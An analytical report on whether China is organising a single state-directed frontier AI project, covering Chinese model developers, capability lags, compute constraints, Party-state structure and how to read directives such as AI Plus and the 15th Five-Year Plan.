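# Chinese policy documents and institutional reorganizations as indicators of AI mobilization

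## What a single state-directed AI project would be, and how China develops AI now

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) noted that China and the United States each have several organisations that build AI models near the frontier, meaning general-purpose models at or close to the highest capability at the time. In China most of these organisations are companies, and they compete with one another for customers, researchers and chips. The Communist Party and the state set the general direction, fund research and plan computing infrastructure, but they do not run the work.

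If China's leaders came to see the most capable AI as decisive for national power, they could gather the country's best researchers and chips into one project under central command, much as the US government gathered physicists to build the atomic bomb. Outsiders trying to detect such a project from public documents would start at a disadvantage. *Wuhan's AI Development*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that the United States and its allies have no reliable system for tracking China's AI progress.

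### Four tests, and three things that fall short of them

A state-directed frontier project is one effort to build a frontier model in which the central state sets the goal, names who does the work and assigns the resources. Four tests follow from that definition:

- A central Party or state body has assigned one goal, such as a model of a stated capability by a stated date.
- One named body answers for reaching the goal and can overrule the ministries, provinces and companies that take part.
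- Compute (the processing power, mainly specialised chips in data centres, that trains and runs AI models) reaches the project by order. Owners hand over chips or machine time because a central allocator tells them to, whatever other customers would have paid.
- The state has reserved people and money for the project, for instance by seconding researchers from their employers and setting aside funds that nobody may spend on anything else.

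An effort must meet all four criteria to count as a single state-directed project. A state laboratory that has to rent its chips on the open market does not qualify, because it is still competing with other developers.

China's drive to make its own semiconductors has a goal, a coordinator and government money, as a single state-directed project would, but buyers still choose between competing products. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told a US House committee that China is pursuing a "Manhattan Project-like program" in chips. *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026) describes government support for makers of chipmaking equipment and a lead role for Huawei in coordinating foundries and toolmakers. Yet Cambricon, a rival chip designer, planned to deliver 500,000 AI accelerators in 2026, against an expected 750,000 of Huawei's newest chip. Chan does not extend the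 Manhattan Project comparison to AI models, and he denies that Chinese policymakers are aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks.

The most visible part of Beijing's AI policy is the promotion of AI use. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) describes how the AI Plus initiative, for example, supports the spread of AI through manufacturing, education, health care and scientific research. Such a campaign produces many high-level documents and mobilises officials across the country without requiring anyone to train a more capable model. Like much of what Beijing does about AI, it could be mistaken for a frontier project.

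Chinese local governments also subsidize many AI companies at once. They give them office space, some compute and access to city and provincial leaders, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. This support helps rival companies survive, whereas a single project would concentrate resources in one effort.

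State backing for a favoured company is the hardest case to classify. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, now has the state among its shareholders, and Graylin writes that its valuation rests partly on an expectation that the state will underwrite its success. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang thinks it naive to see the investment as simple support for a national champion. In *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty* (2026), she interprets it as a way to coordinate DeepSeek's products with the rest of the Chinese supply chain. Under either interpretation, a stake in DeepSeek does not give anyone control over Alibaba's chips or Moonshot's engineers. But a real project would need a responsible body, and a favoured company is an obvious candidate, so this kind of support could gradually turn into a project. The sign of that would be the authorities ordering rivals to give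 up staff and compute to the chosen firm.

State control over what companies may release is a separate matter. Graylin and colleagues cite press reports from July 2026 that Beijing was considering export restrictions on China's most advanced models, although laboratory leaders at the conference reported no pressure to stop publishing their models. Such a restriction would show that the state treats models as strategic goods, but it would pass none of the four tests.

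Some of the disagreement about China's intentions comes from conflating what Beijing wants with how AI development is organized. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* holds that China has tied frontier research and deployment into "a single, state-directed project of geoeconomic power". CSET also counts AGI among the national government's goals. Chan disagrees, and the consultancy Sinolytics found that the central government had not formally made AGI a policy goal, though the government lists AGI theory as a topic for exploratory research. This dispute is about what Beijing wants, while who builds the models, and on whose chips, is a separate question that requires different evidence. A government could want AGI and still leave the work to competing companies, or it could order one national model built without using the term. Jamestown's "project"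 is a strategy for a whole industry, which is compatible with a dozen rival developers.

### Who builds the leading models

The actual number is close to a dozen. The table lists the main developers as of early December 2026, with three of the newer entrants at the bottom.

| Developer | Kind of organisation | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Start-up that began inside a hedge fund | V4 Pro |
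| Alibaba | E-commerce and cloud company | Qwen series |
| ByteDance | Owner of TikTok | Seed series, Doubao chatbot |
| Moonshot AI | Start-up | Kimi K3 (July 2026) |
| MiniMax | Start-up | M4 (December 2026) |
| Zhipu, also known as Z.ai | Company founded by Tsinghua University researchers | GLM-5.4 (November 2026) |
| Meituan | Delivery company | LongCat-2.0 (June 2026) |
| Xiaomi | Phone and car maker | In-house language models |
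| China Telecom | State-owned carrier | Xing4.1-Preview (December 2026) |

Accounts differ on whether the field is shrinking. Graylin saw far fewer models on the Shanghai exhibition floor in July than the hundred-odd of a year earlier, and says consolidation is well advanced. Osawa, in *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, reported in October that three well-known companies from other parts of the tech industry had entered the field. These accounts can both be right, because small developers have dropped out while rich companies from neighbouring industries have entered. In both cases, market forces are determining which companies compete.

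The companies also recruit their own staff and raise their own money. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026) reports that DeepSeek hopes to at least double the size of all its departments in pursuit of AGI, and that Zhipu plans to fund its own attempt through a domestic share listing. Zhipu had already listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and by July investors valued it at $65 billion, on 2025 revenue of $105 million. China Telecom, the only developer in the table that the central state owns outright, trains a fairly small model alongside the others. On the public record, the Chinese model industry in late 2026 passes none of the four tests.

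### How far behind they are

The size of the lag matters because China's leaders have less reason to replace the country's AI companies if they are content with those companies' progress. The most careful figures come from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which runs the models itself on a common set of tests. In April, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of about six months. The research group Epoch AI calculates an average lag of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen.

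Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July with 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size), looked even closer to the US frontier. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 (2026) noted that it ranked third on an independent index after one day of testing. British and American government testers then found a wide gap in hacking ability. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they report that K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. K3 did not gain full control of the target on any of 41 software vulnerabilities, while the best US models did so on about 20.

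Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) puts the performance gap between US and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, citing Stanford University's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent in October. These figures compare performance at one moment, and a small difference in scores can hide a long lag when a test has become too easy to separate the leading models. In CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, the gap depended heavily on the test. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent on a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, against 92.9 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On a software test that CAISI keeps private so that developers can't train for it, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and Mythos Preview scored 80.1 percent. Lag in months seems a better measure, and four to eight months is a fair estimate for mid-2026.

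The gap may soon widen. Zhipu did not release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November as planned, and Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses its computing power abroad, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). The causes include a shortage of chips and US companies' improved ability to prevent distillation, the training of a model on the answers of a more capable one.

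### Compute as the binding limit

Practitioners told Graylin in July that Huawei's AI chips were roughly two generations behind the international leaders. Chinese companies therefore still trained their frontier models largely on recent Nvidia hardware that they accessed through partners abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this practice. According to Cornelißen (2026), *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, anyone supplying US chips to a data centre outside the United States needs a licence if the centre offers Chinese firms more than the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 330 of its newer B200s. Frontier training uses far more chips than that. Chinese companies are also short of capital. Chan compares Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion over three years with the $650 billion that four US companies planned to spend in 2026 alone.

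When MiniMax released M4, its founder Yan Junjie scored the model 50 out of 100 and blamed limited computing power. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, includes his remark but otherwise reports rapid growth. According to the article, China's AI computing capacity grew 146 percent in the year to September 2026, and suppliers shipped about 2 million data-centre accelerators in the first half of the year. Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 on 50,000 domestic chips, equal to about 2.5 percent of those shipments, and China Telecom used 8,192 for its model. China has many chips, but they are spread across different owners and sites, and much of their time goes to running models for customers.

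This is the strongest practical argument for a central project, since a state that can command the allocation of chips could in principle assemble more compute for one training run than any single company can. The chips would still have to be close together and linked by fast connections, which takes more than an order. The US rule may strengthen the argument. While the best Chinese models depended on chips in foreign data centres, Beijing could not reassign a large part of the relevant compute. If companies have to use computing power in China instead, the state can ration it.

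### The Party decides and the state executes

Any decision to start such a project would come from the Party. Its congress meets every five years and elects a Central Committee of about 200 full members, which usually meets once a year. Between those meetings, power rests with the Politburo, and above all with its seven-member Standing Committee, led by General Secretary Xi Jinping. The Politburo had 24 members when the Party last chose it in 2022.

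The premier heads the State Council, China's cabinet, which turns the Party's decisions into plans, regulations and budgets. The ministries beneath it do the detailed work, and three of them matter most for AI. The National Development and Reform Commission handles economic planning and large investments, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industry and telecommunications, and the Ministry of Science and Technology handles research. The science ministry was the key agency for AI between 2017 and early 2020, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025). The provinces rank below the central government, and each has a governor and a Party secretary who outranks the governor. State-owned enterprises, such as China Telecom, are partly outside this hierarchy. They sell on the market, but the Party chooses the heads of the largest ones.

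The Party directs the state through its control over appointments. Ministers, governors and the chairmen of big state companies depend on the Party's personnel system for their current and next posts, so they must follow Party decisions even where no law requires it. But the Party has no power stations or research grants of its own. It needs the state's budgets, licences and staff, so a Politburo decision has to pass down through state bodies before it takes effect.

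Provincial governments would resist an order to create a single national project. Graylin reports that regional leaders' careers depend on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation output, and social stability. A province that gives up its best AI company's engineers and chips to a national project does worse on at least three of these four measures. Provincial officials therefore have good reason to keep backing their own firms until someone with authority over their careers explicitly tells them to stop.

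### Why documents carry information, and where they fail

A frontier project would generate paperwork because it would depend on thousands of officials, most of whom will not act against their local interest without a written instruction to point to. Grid companies would have to supply power, data-centre owners would have to give up capacity, universities would have to release staff and finance bureaus would have to move money. Each instruction would lead to more documents, as provinces issue implementing plans and institutes advertise for engineers. Such documents can reveal even activities that nobody wants to publicise. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes how Reuters reporters used more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents to piece together how Chinese organisations train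 their own models on the output of US ones.

Beijing can also classify its instructions, which makes a lack of public documents hard to interpret. The chip drive, for example, has been only partly visible. China announced in 2014 that it meant to lead in every major segment of the semiconductor industry by 2030. But Chan had no Chinese announcement to cite for the prototype of an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine in a Shenzhen laboratory, and relied on a Reuters report. US-led controls keep this kind of machine from Chinese chipmakers.

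## How to read a Party or State Council directive

A directive is a formal document, written in a standard format, in which Chinese Party or state bodies tell lower bodies what to do. Two directives on the same subject can use nearly all the same nouns and still commit the government to quite different things. The differences are in details that press summaries tend to omit, such as the issuing body, the verb attached to each task, and who is named as responsible for the result. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), which sets out AI Plus, is a good example because its full text is public and it follows the standard format.

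### Issuer, addressees and type of document

The AI Plus directive is numbered State Council [2025] Document No. 11, which means the cabinet issued it in its own name. It is addressed to the governments of all provinces and to all ministries and commissions under the State Council, so it binds the whole civilian administration. Companies are not addressees, but the directive calls on officials to support and encourage them.

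Joint directives from the Party's Central Committee and the State Council reach further than those from the State Council alone, because they also go to Party committees, and therefore to the provincial Party secretaries. A project that had to take engineers and chips away from provinces would probably need a joint directive. A single ministry can instruct its own local offices but has no authority over other ministries of the same rank. When several ministries sign a document together, each has accepted the text, and the first one named usually leads.

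Since 2012, common regulations for Party and government offices have defined fifteen types of official document, of which three matter most here. A decision (决定) records what leaders have resolved on an important matter. A notice (通知) passes on something that recipients must carry out or know about. Opinions (意见) set out how to handle an important problem. Despite their English name, opinions can impose requirements. The AI Plus directive is a set of opinions, and it requires every region and department to ensure "effective execution".

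Plans (规划) and action plans (行动计划) are not on the list of fifteen, so officials send them out attached to a notice. *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), the first national AI plan, opens with such a notice, Document No. 35 of 2017, in which the State Council instructs recipients to "carefully implement" the plan. A plan usually covers many years and sets a direction, while an action plan covers a few years and sets more specific tasks. The five-year plan follows a separate process in which the Central Committee writes recommendations, the State Council drafts the plan from them, and the National People's Congress, the legislature, adopts it. The five-year plan has the widest authority of any of these documents but very little operational detail.

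The regulations define the purpose of each document type but do not strictly rank them. As a rule of thumb, when the same body issues all three, a decision outweighs opinions, and opinions outweigh a routine notice. The issuer matters more than the type, so a State Council notice outweighs a ministry's decision, and an attached plan has the authority of the body that sent it.

### Verbs

Officials can tell how hard to push a task from the verb attached to it. The National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026) uses a wide range of these verbs for AI and its underlying technologies. No official scale ranks them, so the order in the table is a judgement.

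| Wording | Chinese | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt unconventional measures | 超常规措施 | Breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, basic software and three other fields |
| Fully implement | 全面实施 | AI Plus |
| Accelerate | 加快 | Groups of computing centres at national hubs |
| Encourage | 鼓励 | Multimodal models, AI agents, embodied and swarm intelligence |
| Explore | 探索 | Development paths for general AI |
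| Study the case for building | 论证建设 | Very large AI computing clusters |

Officials can cite the phrase "unconventional measures" to justify departing from normal funding and hiring procedures. "Explore" allows them to try something without requiring a result, so an official who finds nothing has not failed.

The last row deserves the most attention from anyone looking for a state-directed frontier project, because such a project would need a very large cluster. In March 2026 the government had committed itself only to studying whether to build one. The Plan has the same wording, 论证建设, for an international research station on the Moon. If a later directive dropped the first two characters and left 建设, "build", the change would be tiny on the page and would mean that the state had moved from studying such clusters to ordering them. (AI Plus had already told officials to accelerate breakthroughs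 in the technology of very large clusters, which is a research task and orders nobody to build one.)

Readers usually interpret graded wording by comparing the same passage across successive documents. The German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic think tank, traces one example through three five-year plans in *China's Next Technology Push*. The 2016 plan called on China to "participate in" global economic governance, the 2021 plan called for "active participation", and the 2026 plan made it a goal to "lead". The Fund concludes that China now sees itself as shaping the international system.

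The conclusion is reasonable, but the second step is better supported than the first. The second rests on a new verb, which appears in the Chinese section heading, 积极参与和引领 ("actively participate in and lead"). The first rests on one adverb, and translators add and drop adverbs freely, so it needs checking against the Chinese text of both older plans. "Lead" applies to economic governance in general. The 2026 Plan's chapter on digital policy still uses "actively participate in" for the international governance of AI, so the heading does not prove that Beijing has announced a bid to lead AI governance.

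### Responsible bodies, deadlines, targets and money

The closing paragraphs of a directive are worth reading first because they usually deal with implementation, and tasks that nobody is responsible for often stay undone. The only body AI Plus names there is the National Development and Reform Commission, which "shall strengthen overall coordination", while regions are to adapt the work to local conditions. A coordinator of this kind can convene meetings and collect reports but can't overrule a province, and the invitation to adapt gives provinces room to do what they already wanted. Stronger directives list the tasks one by one and name a lead agency for each.

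Dates show which results the leaders intend to check. AI Plus sets deadlines in 2027, 2030 and 2035, and its only numerical targets are adoption rates for AI devices and agents, above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. The paragraph on making models more capable has no date or measurable goal, so an official who has to report progress in 2027 will count users.

Five-year plans also distinguish between binding targets (约束性), which the government undertakes to deliver and holds officials responsible for, and anticipatory targets (预期性), which describe what the government expects to happen, mostly through the market. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation from a project on Chinese legal reform, includes the full list of 20 headline indicators. Eight are binding and cover schooling, carbon emissions, clean energy, air, water, forests, grain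 and energy production, while the other twelve are anticipatory. None of the 20 concerns AI. The closest are two anticipatory targets, for research spending to grow by more than 7 percent a year and for the digital economy to reach 12.5 percent of output.

The absence of a binding AI target barely lowers the probability that a project exists. Binding indicators mostly protect things that local officials would otherwise neglect. The list has no target for semiconductors either, even though the chip drive is the closest thing China has to a technology project under central command. A binding AI target would be a surprise worth investigating.

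AI Plus calls for more "financial and government fiscal support" but does not specify an amount. This is normal for a central directive, because finance departments allocate funds through separate documents. A directive that named a sum and a single recipient for it would be unusual.

### The documents that follow

After a central directive, ministries and provinces write their own plans. Five months after the State Council's 2017 plan, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued a three-year action plan for the AI industry. DigiChina's *Translation* of it points to concrete metrics for measuring progress through 2020. The education ministry followed with a plan for universities. CSET's English translation, *Artificial Intelligence Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education*, shows that the ministry wrote the plan "specifically to implement" the State Council notice,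 which it cites by number.

AI Plus is now going through the same process. In July 2026 the Chongqing Municipal Government sent its districts an AI development plan to 2030, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026). The plan repeats the national target of more than 90 percent adoption and adds a local target of a core AI industry worth more than 250 billion yuan.

These later documents show what lower officials thought the directive meant, which is sometimes less than its wording suggests. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, traced what followed the Politburo's endorsement of general AI in 2023. The industry ministry made general AI a focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. It wanted projects to build data centres with 1,024 AI chips by 2025, while companies in the United States were already building clusters of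 about 100,000. The ministry had not taken the endorsement as an order to build a frontier model, though the Politburo may have meant it as one.

The number of follow-up documents is poor evidence of mobilization, though. Chongqing copied its 90 percent target from the State Council. If thirty provinces publish AI plans, they confirm only what outsiders already knew, that one central directive went out and that provinces obey such directives.

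Citations by document number can also reveal directives that were never published. Officials choose whether to publish each document, and the Chongqing plan carries a line stating that the city releases it publicly (此件公开发布). A secret directive still needs a number so that lower offices can refer to it. If a university or a grid company cited a central document on computing power that nobody outside could find, the citation would show that the document existed, and perhaps who issued it and when. A frontier project would be more likely to leave this kind of trail than to produce thirty provincial plans, because its instructions would concern a few named institutions.

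### Set phrases

The Party leadership fixes the wording of certain set phrases (tifa, 提法), which lower bodies repeat exactly. Analysts watch for when these phrases appear, change and disappear. China Electronics News (2026), a Chinese trade newspaper, traces a recent example. The Party's annual economic conference first used "deepen and expand AI Plus" (深化拓展“人工智能+”) in December 2025. In March 2026 the phrase appeared in the premier's work report to the legislature and at the head of the five-year plan's part on digital policy. It had spread word for word from a Party meeting to the state's main planning document in three months, as phrases do when leaders want officials to act on them.

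A phrase can also gain prominence because a policy is failing. The 2021 plan called once for strengthening companies as the main force in innovation, while the 2026 Plan devotes a chapter to the idea. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the new plan, Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, reads this as an admission that the problem remains and is getting worse, since too many discoveries still come from state universities and institutes that have little sense of the market. The chapter's content is also relevant to the question of a state-directed project, because it gives companies that lead state-funded research more say over the technical route, the partners and the money, which is roughly the opposite of putting them under a central command.

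### General AI, worked through

The phrase 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) is translated here as "general AI". The first two characters mean general or general-purpose, and the last four mean artificial intelligence. English versions use either "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) or "general-purpose AI", a term that would cover any chatbot that can both write a letter and debug a program.

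The term "general AI" entered national policy in the 2017 plan. According to *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan 2026), the plan uses it once, in a call for research on "data-driven" mathematical models and theories of general AI. A theory topic in a long research agenda commits a funding agency to some grants. The document type and the verb therefore make it hard to accept the reading in a CSET study of Chinese scientific papers, which treats the plan as the announcement of China's intent to build AGI.

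In April 2023, a few months after the launch of ChatGPT, the readout of a Politburo meeting called for attention to the development of general AI and for an "innovation ecosystem" around it. ChinaTalk identifies this as the first time China's top leaders had used the term "general AI". A readout is short and names no tasks, so officials look to the Party press for guidance on what it means. That guidance came a couple of months later, when an article in *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, referred to the Politburo meeting and contrasted general AI with specialised AI, which can do only one kind of task.

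The article doesn't clearly prove that the Politburo meant general-purpose AI, although Chan and the sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate between two invented speakers both treat it as proof. The same passage, which Chan prints in full, gives "strong AI" (强人工智能) as another name for general AI and describes it as able to "generalize and make inferences in a human-like way". Strong AI is the older term for a machine with something like a human mind. But the abilities in the article's example, combining text, images and speech and applying past experience to a new task, were starting to appear in large models in 2023. The writer may not have distinguished between general-purpose AI and a machine with a humanlike mind.

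Then the phrase faded from central documents. Xi Jinping did not use it at a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, and it does not appear in AI Plus, issued four months later. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) argues that the term's absence does not matter much, because an earlier speech by Xi "presupposed AGI ambitions" without it and the Party's standing phrase "new generation AI" has included generalisable intelligence since 2017. That may be true, but if a speech counts equally with or without the phrase, the wording of documents can't be used to test the claim, and the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

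General AI reappeared in March 2026 in the 15th Five-Year Plan. In the EUCLERA translation, the government will encourage several kinds of AI innovation "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI", but the translator added "actively", which is not in the Chinese (探索通用人工智能发展路径). One chapter later, the Chinese does have "actively explore" (积极探索), about using digital technology to improve local health care and fairness in education, and there the translation omits "actively". The Chinese wording is therefore stronger for local health care and education than for general AI, but someone comparing the verbs in English would conclude that Beijing was keener on general AI.

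#### The case for "general-purpose AI"

Hannas, Chang and colleagues, in *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022), make the most detailed argument about what 通用人工智能 means. "General" (通用) modifies "artificial intelligence" as a whole, so the phrase describes AI that is general rather than an artificial copy of "general intelligence", a concept from the study of human minds. The order 人工通用智能 would match the English "AGI" more closely, but they found it far less common. They examined hundreds of Chinese documents and concluded that the phrase refers to a search for more broadly capable AI, which might end up below, at or above human level. CSET's translator gives the same reason for choosing "general purpose AI" in a note to *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, an essay by Zhu, who founded a Beijing institute devoted to general AI.

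Chan found that Beijing city's 2023 measures on general AI also use "AI" and "general AI" almost interchangeably, and that they offer the usual support for computing, data, models and applications.

None of this shows that Chinese ambitions are modest. Hannas and colleagues think the results of Chinese research will be as momentous as human-level AI would be, whatever they are called. They object to the English term because they consider it too tied to human psychology to be useful.

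#### The case for "AGI"

通用人工智能 is also the usual Chinese term for AGI. Hannas and colleagues accept the translation, and the University of Hong Kong's interpreting glossary entry, *artificial general intelligence (AGI) 通用人工智慧*, gives its traditional-character form. By 2023 Chinese officials had heard a great deal about AGI from companies and scientists, so they almost certainly knew the phrase was associated with it. ChinaTalk's believer reasonably asks how the Politburo could have discussed the phrase just after ChatGPT's release without talking about human-level machines.

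The wording of the 2026 Plan provides a better argument than either of these. The Plan calls for exploring paths towards general AI, and immediately afterwards for developing "general large models" (通用大模型) alongside models for particular industries. The second term covers the general-purpose models that a dozen Chinese companies already sell. General AI in this passage must therefore mean something that does not exist yet and is more general than the models of early 2026. That brings it close to AGI, even if it falls short of a machine that can do everything a person can. The same argument would not have worked in 2023, when general-purpose models were themselves new in China.

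The Plan's list of frontier science projects also includes an instruction to "build" (构建) a brain-inspired general intelligence system, a much stronger verb than "explore". But the item appears under brain science, beside research on brain diseases, and not under AI, where the list has chips, basic software, model architectures, interpretability and data security. It names no institution, date or budget. It most likely means a research programme for neuroscientists, of a kind China has funded for years. That judgement would have to change if a later document assigned the system to a named laboratory with its own computing cluster.

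#### What would settle it

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, avoided this ambiguity in the speech that Chan quotes. He used the English letters AGI, defined it as a system with human-level general cognitive abilities, and went on to discuss superintelligence that improves itself. A directive would be equally clear if it defined general AI by comparison with people, used a term such as 超级智能 (superintelligence), or set a capability for a model to reach by a given year. A sentence on "general AI such as large language models" would instead mean that the drafters had existing products in mind.

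On current evidence, the phrase probably meant little more than "AI like ChatGPT" in 2023 and means something more ambitious in the 2026 Plan. Johanna Costigan, in the DigiChina forum, calls the official signals on AGI sparse but finds it telling that they exist at all. For judging whether a directive sets up a single project, however, the verb matters more than the translation. A directive to "explore AGI" would leave the work to whoever chose to do it, whereas one telling a single laboratory to "build a general-purpose model", with a date and an allocation of chips, would create a state-directed frontier project even if the drafters did not have AGI in mind.

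### Letting a machine do the reading

Chinese governments publish more than any analyst can read, so several research groups have tried to automate part of the job. The crudest method is counting words. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, notes in the DigiChina forum that the 2026 Plan mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the 2021 plan. This is good evidence that AI has moved from one sector among many to a theme of the whole economic plan, but almost no evidence about a frontier project. The count rises whenever drafters add AI to another field, and the 2026 Plan includes AI in farming, elderly care, tourism and disaster relief. An order to build one national model might take a single sentence and add only one or two mentions, and a secret order would add none.

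Julian TszKin Chan (not the Kyle Chan quoted above) and Weifeng Zhong describe a subtler measure, the Policy Change Index, in *Reading China* (2018). It uses the full text of *People's Daily* going back to the newspaper's early years. They train a model on five years of articles to predict which ones the editors put on the front page, then test it on articles from the next quarter. If the predictions suddenly become less accurate, the editors have begun to promote different subjects, and the index rises. Nobody has to give the model a list of topics or interpret the articles for it.

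In its developers' test on past data, the index picks up turning points such as the Great Leap Forward of 1958 and the economic reforms that began in 1978. These were upheavals in the whole of national policy, and the developers already knew about them when they designed the index. Starting an AI project would be a much smaller event in a newspaper that covers everything from harvests to diplomacy. The index also shows only that priorities have changed, so somebody has to read the articles to learn what changed. And it depends on publicity. The Party used the front page in 1958 because it wanted millions of people to act, while a frontier project would need a few thousand, whom officials could instruct privately.

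*Decoding China's Industrial Policies* (2025), by Hanming Fang, Ming Li and Guangli Lu, draws on about three million documents that central, provincial and municipal governments issued between 2000 and 2022. The study uses large language models to pick out the documents on industrial policy and record each one's target industry, aims, tone (supportive or restrictive), policy tools and relation to documents from higher levels. This is in effect the reading procedure described above, applied to more documents than a human team could read.

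The researchers set out to explain past policy and do not claim to predict anything, so the method has no forecasting record to judge. Their dataset could still help detect a project by showing how often Chinese governments issue directives that name a single recipient, and therefore whether a new one is unusual. It would need to be extended past 2022, since it stops at about the time ChatGPT appeared. Its three million documents are all public, so it would miss classified directives, and because lower governments copy central directives, one decision can look like a nationwide surge. A language model that missed the difference between 论证建设 (study whether to build) and 建设 (build) would also miss the change that matters most.

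Of the three studies, only the 2022 one by Hannas and colleagues was designed to monitor Chinese AI. They wanted a "watchboard" like those intelligence services use for warning. They divided the field into mainstream machine learning, brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces, and described the work of some 30 organisations as a first list to watch. They then built a database and a prototype, with lists of indicators and keywords that would let analysts capture events in Chinese AI and perhaps forecast them. In a later search of this kind, covering papers published between 2018 and 2022, CSET found that most dealt with routine applications but a significant number concerned technologies that could lead to AGI.

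That finding shows what Chinese scientists are working on. It is weak evidence that anyone ordered the work, since thousands of researchers can choose the same topic because it is fashionable. Keyword searches can also mislead. A search for 通用人工智能 would have flagged Beijing city's 2023 measures, which offered ordinary support to ordinary AI companies, and missed AI Plus completely. Hannas and colleagues acknowledged that they might have missed a transformative development "happening in a provincial lab or hiding in plain sight". DeepSeek became a company the year after they published, growing out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou.

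## What the AI Plus directive and the 15th Five-Year Plan order

The AI Plus directive of August 2025 and the 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 set most of what Chinese officials must do about AI until 2030. They direct officials to spread AI through the economy, end the country's dependence on foreign chips and software, and support research on better models. Neither orders anyone to build a frontier model, but each has clauses that a later directive could turn into an order for a state-directed project.

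### What AI Plus asks for

AI Plus covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. Nearly all the tasks involve using AI. The State Council wants factories to apply it from design to production, farmers to get smart machinery and drones, and consumers to buy AI phones, home devices and robots. It wants virtual teachers in schools, assisted diagnosis in clinics, and AI in public tenders and disaster warnings. It also wants China to help developing countries build up their own AI.

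The science field comes closest to frontier work. It includes large scientific models to speed up discovery, and joint research between AI and areas such as quantum technology and biomanufacturing. But these are tools for other disciplines, and a laboratory could meet the demand with a fairly small model trained on protein or materials data.

Eight supports underpin the six fields: model capability, data, computing power, conditions for developing applications, open-source software, talent, policy and law, and security. Under model capability, the State Council asks for basic theory, new architectures, more efficient ways to train and run models, and "multi-path technology exploration". Exploring many paths suits a country with a dozen competing developers, whereas a single frontier project would eventually have to choose one, because it would commit a large share of the available chips to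 one training run.

Two other supports also suit competing developers better than a single central project. The open-source support directs officials to promote the sharing of models, tools and datasets, and universities to consider giving students course credit for their contributions. A government that regarded its best model as a strategic weapon would be unlikely to encourage this sharing. On talent, the State Council backs companies that use shares and stock options to attract and keep researchers, which would hinder a central project that needed those researchers to leave.

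On state investment, AI Plus calls only for better evaluation and risk management of state-owned capital in AI, and has no explicit warning about waste. In Chapter 16 of the Five-Year Plan, the National People's Congress does tell governments to avoid building too far ahead of demand and to avoid inefficient investment (避免过度超前建设和低效无效投资). This applies to all government investment. But Chapter 7 calls for building new infrastructure, including computing, "moderately ahead" of demand (适度超前), so officials could cite the plan either to approve a giant data centre or to stop it.

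### The manufacturing opinions and the plans that followed

The *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) is the most detailed of the early follow-up documents. The industry ministry (MIIT) and seven other bodies adopted it in December 2025 and published it in January. It sets far more numerical targets than AI Plus. By 2027 the ministries want 1,000 industrial agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), 100 high-quality industrial datasets, 500 typical uses and 1,000 model companies for others to copy.

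They also want to "promote the deep application of three to five general purpose large models" in manufacturing. This is a goal for using models, not a plan to cut the field to a handful, and it doesn't specify who builds them or how many others exist. It could still become important if the ministry published a list of the chosen models and told state-owned manufacturers to buy only those, because the companies behind them would gain revenue and data that their rivals lost.

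The goal of fostering two or three "ecosystem-dominating enterprises" with global influence is closer to picking winners, though it would still leave more than one. The ministries describe their approach as "market-led", and they encourage local governments to hand out vouchers that help companies pay for computing power and models. The vouchers don't put anyone's chips under central control.

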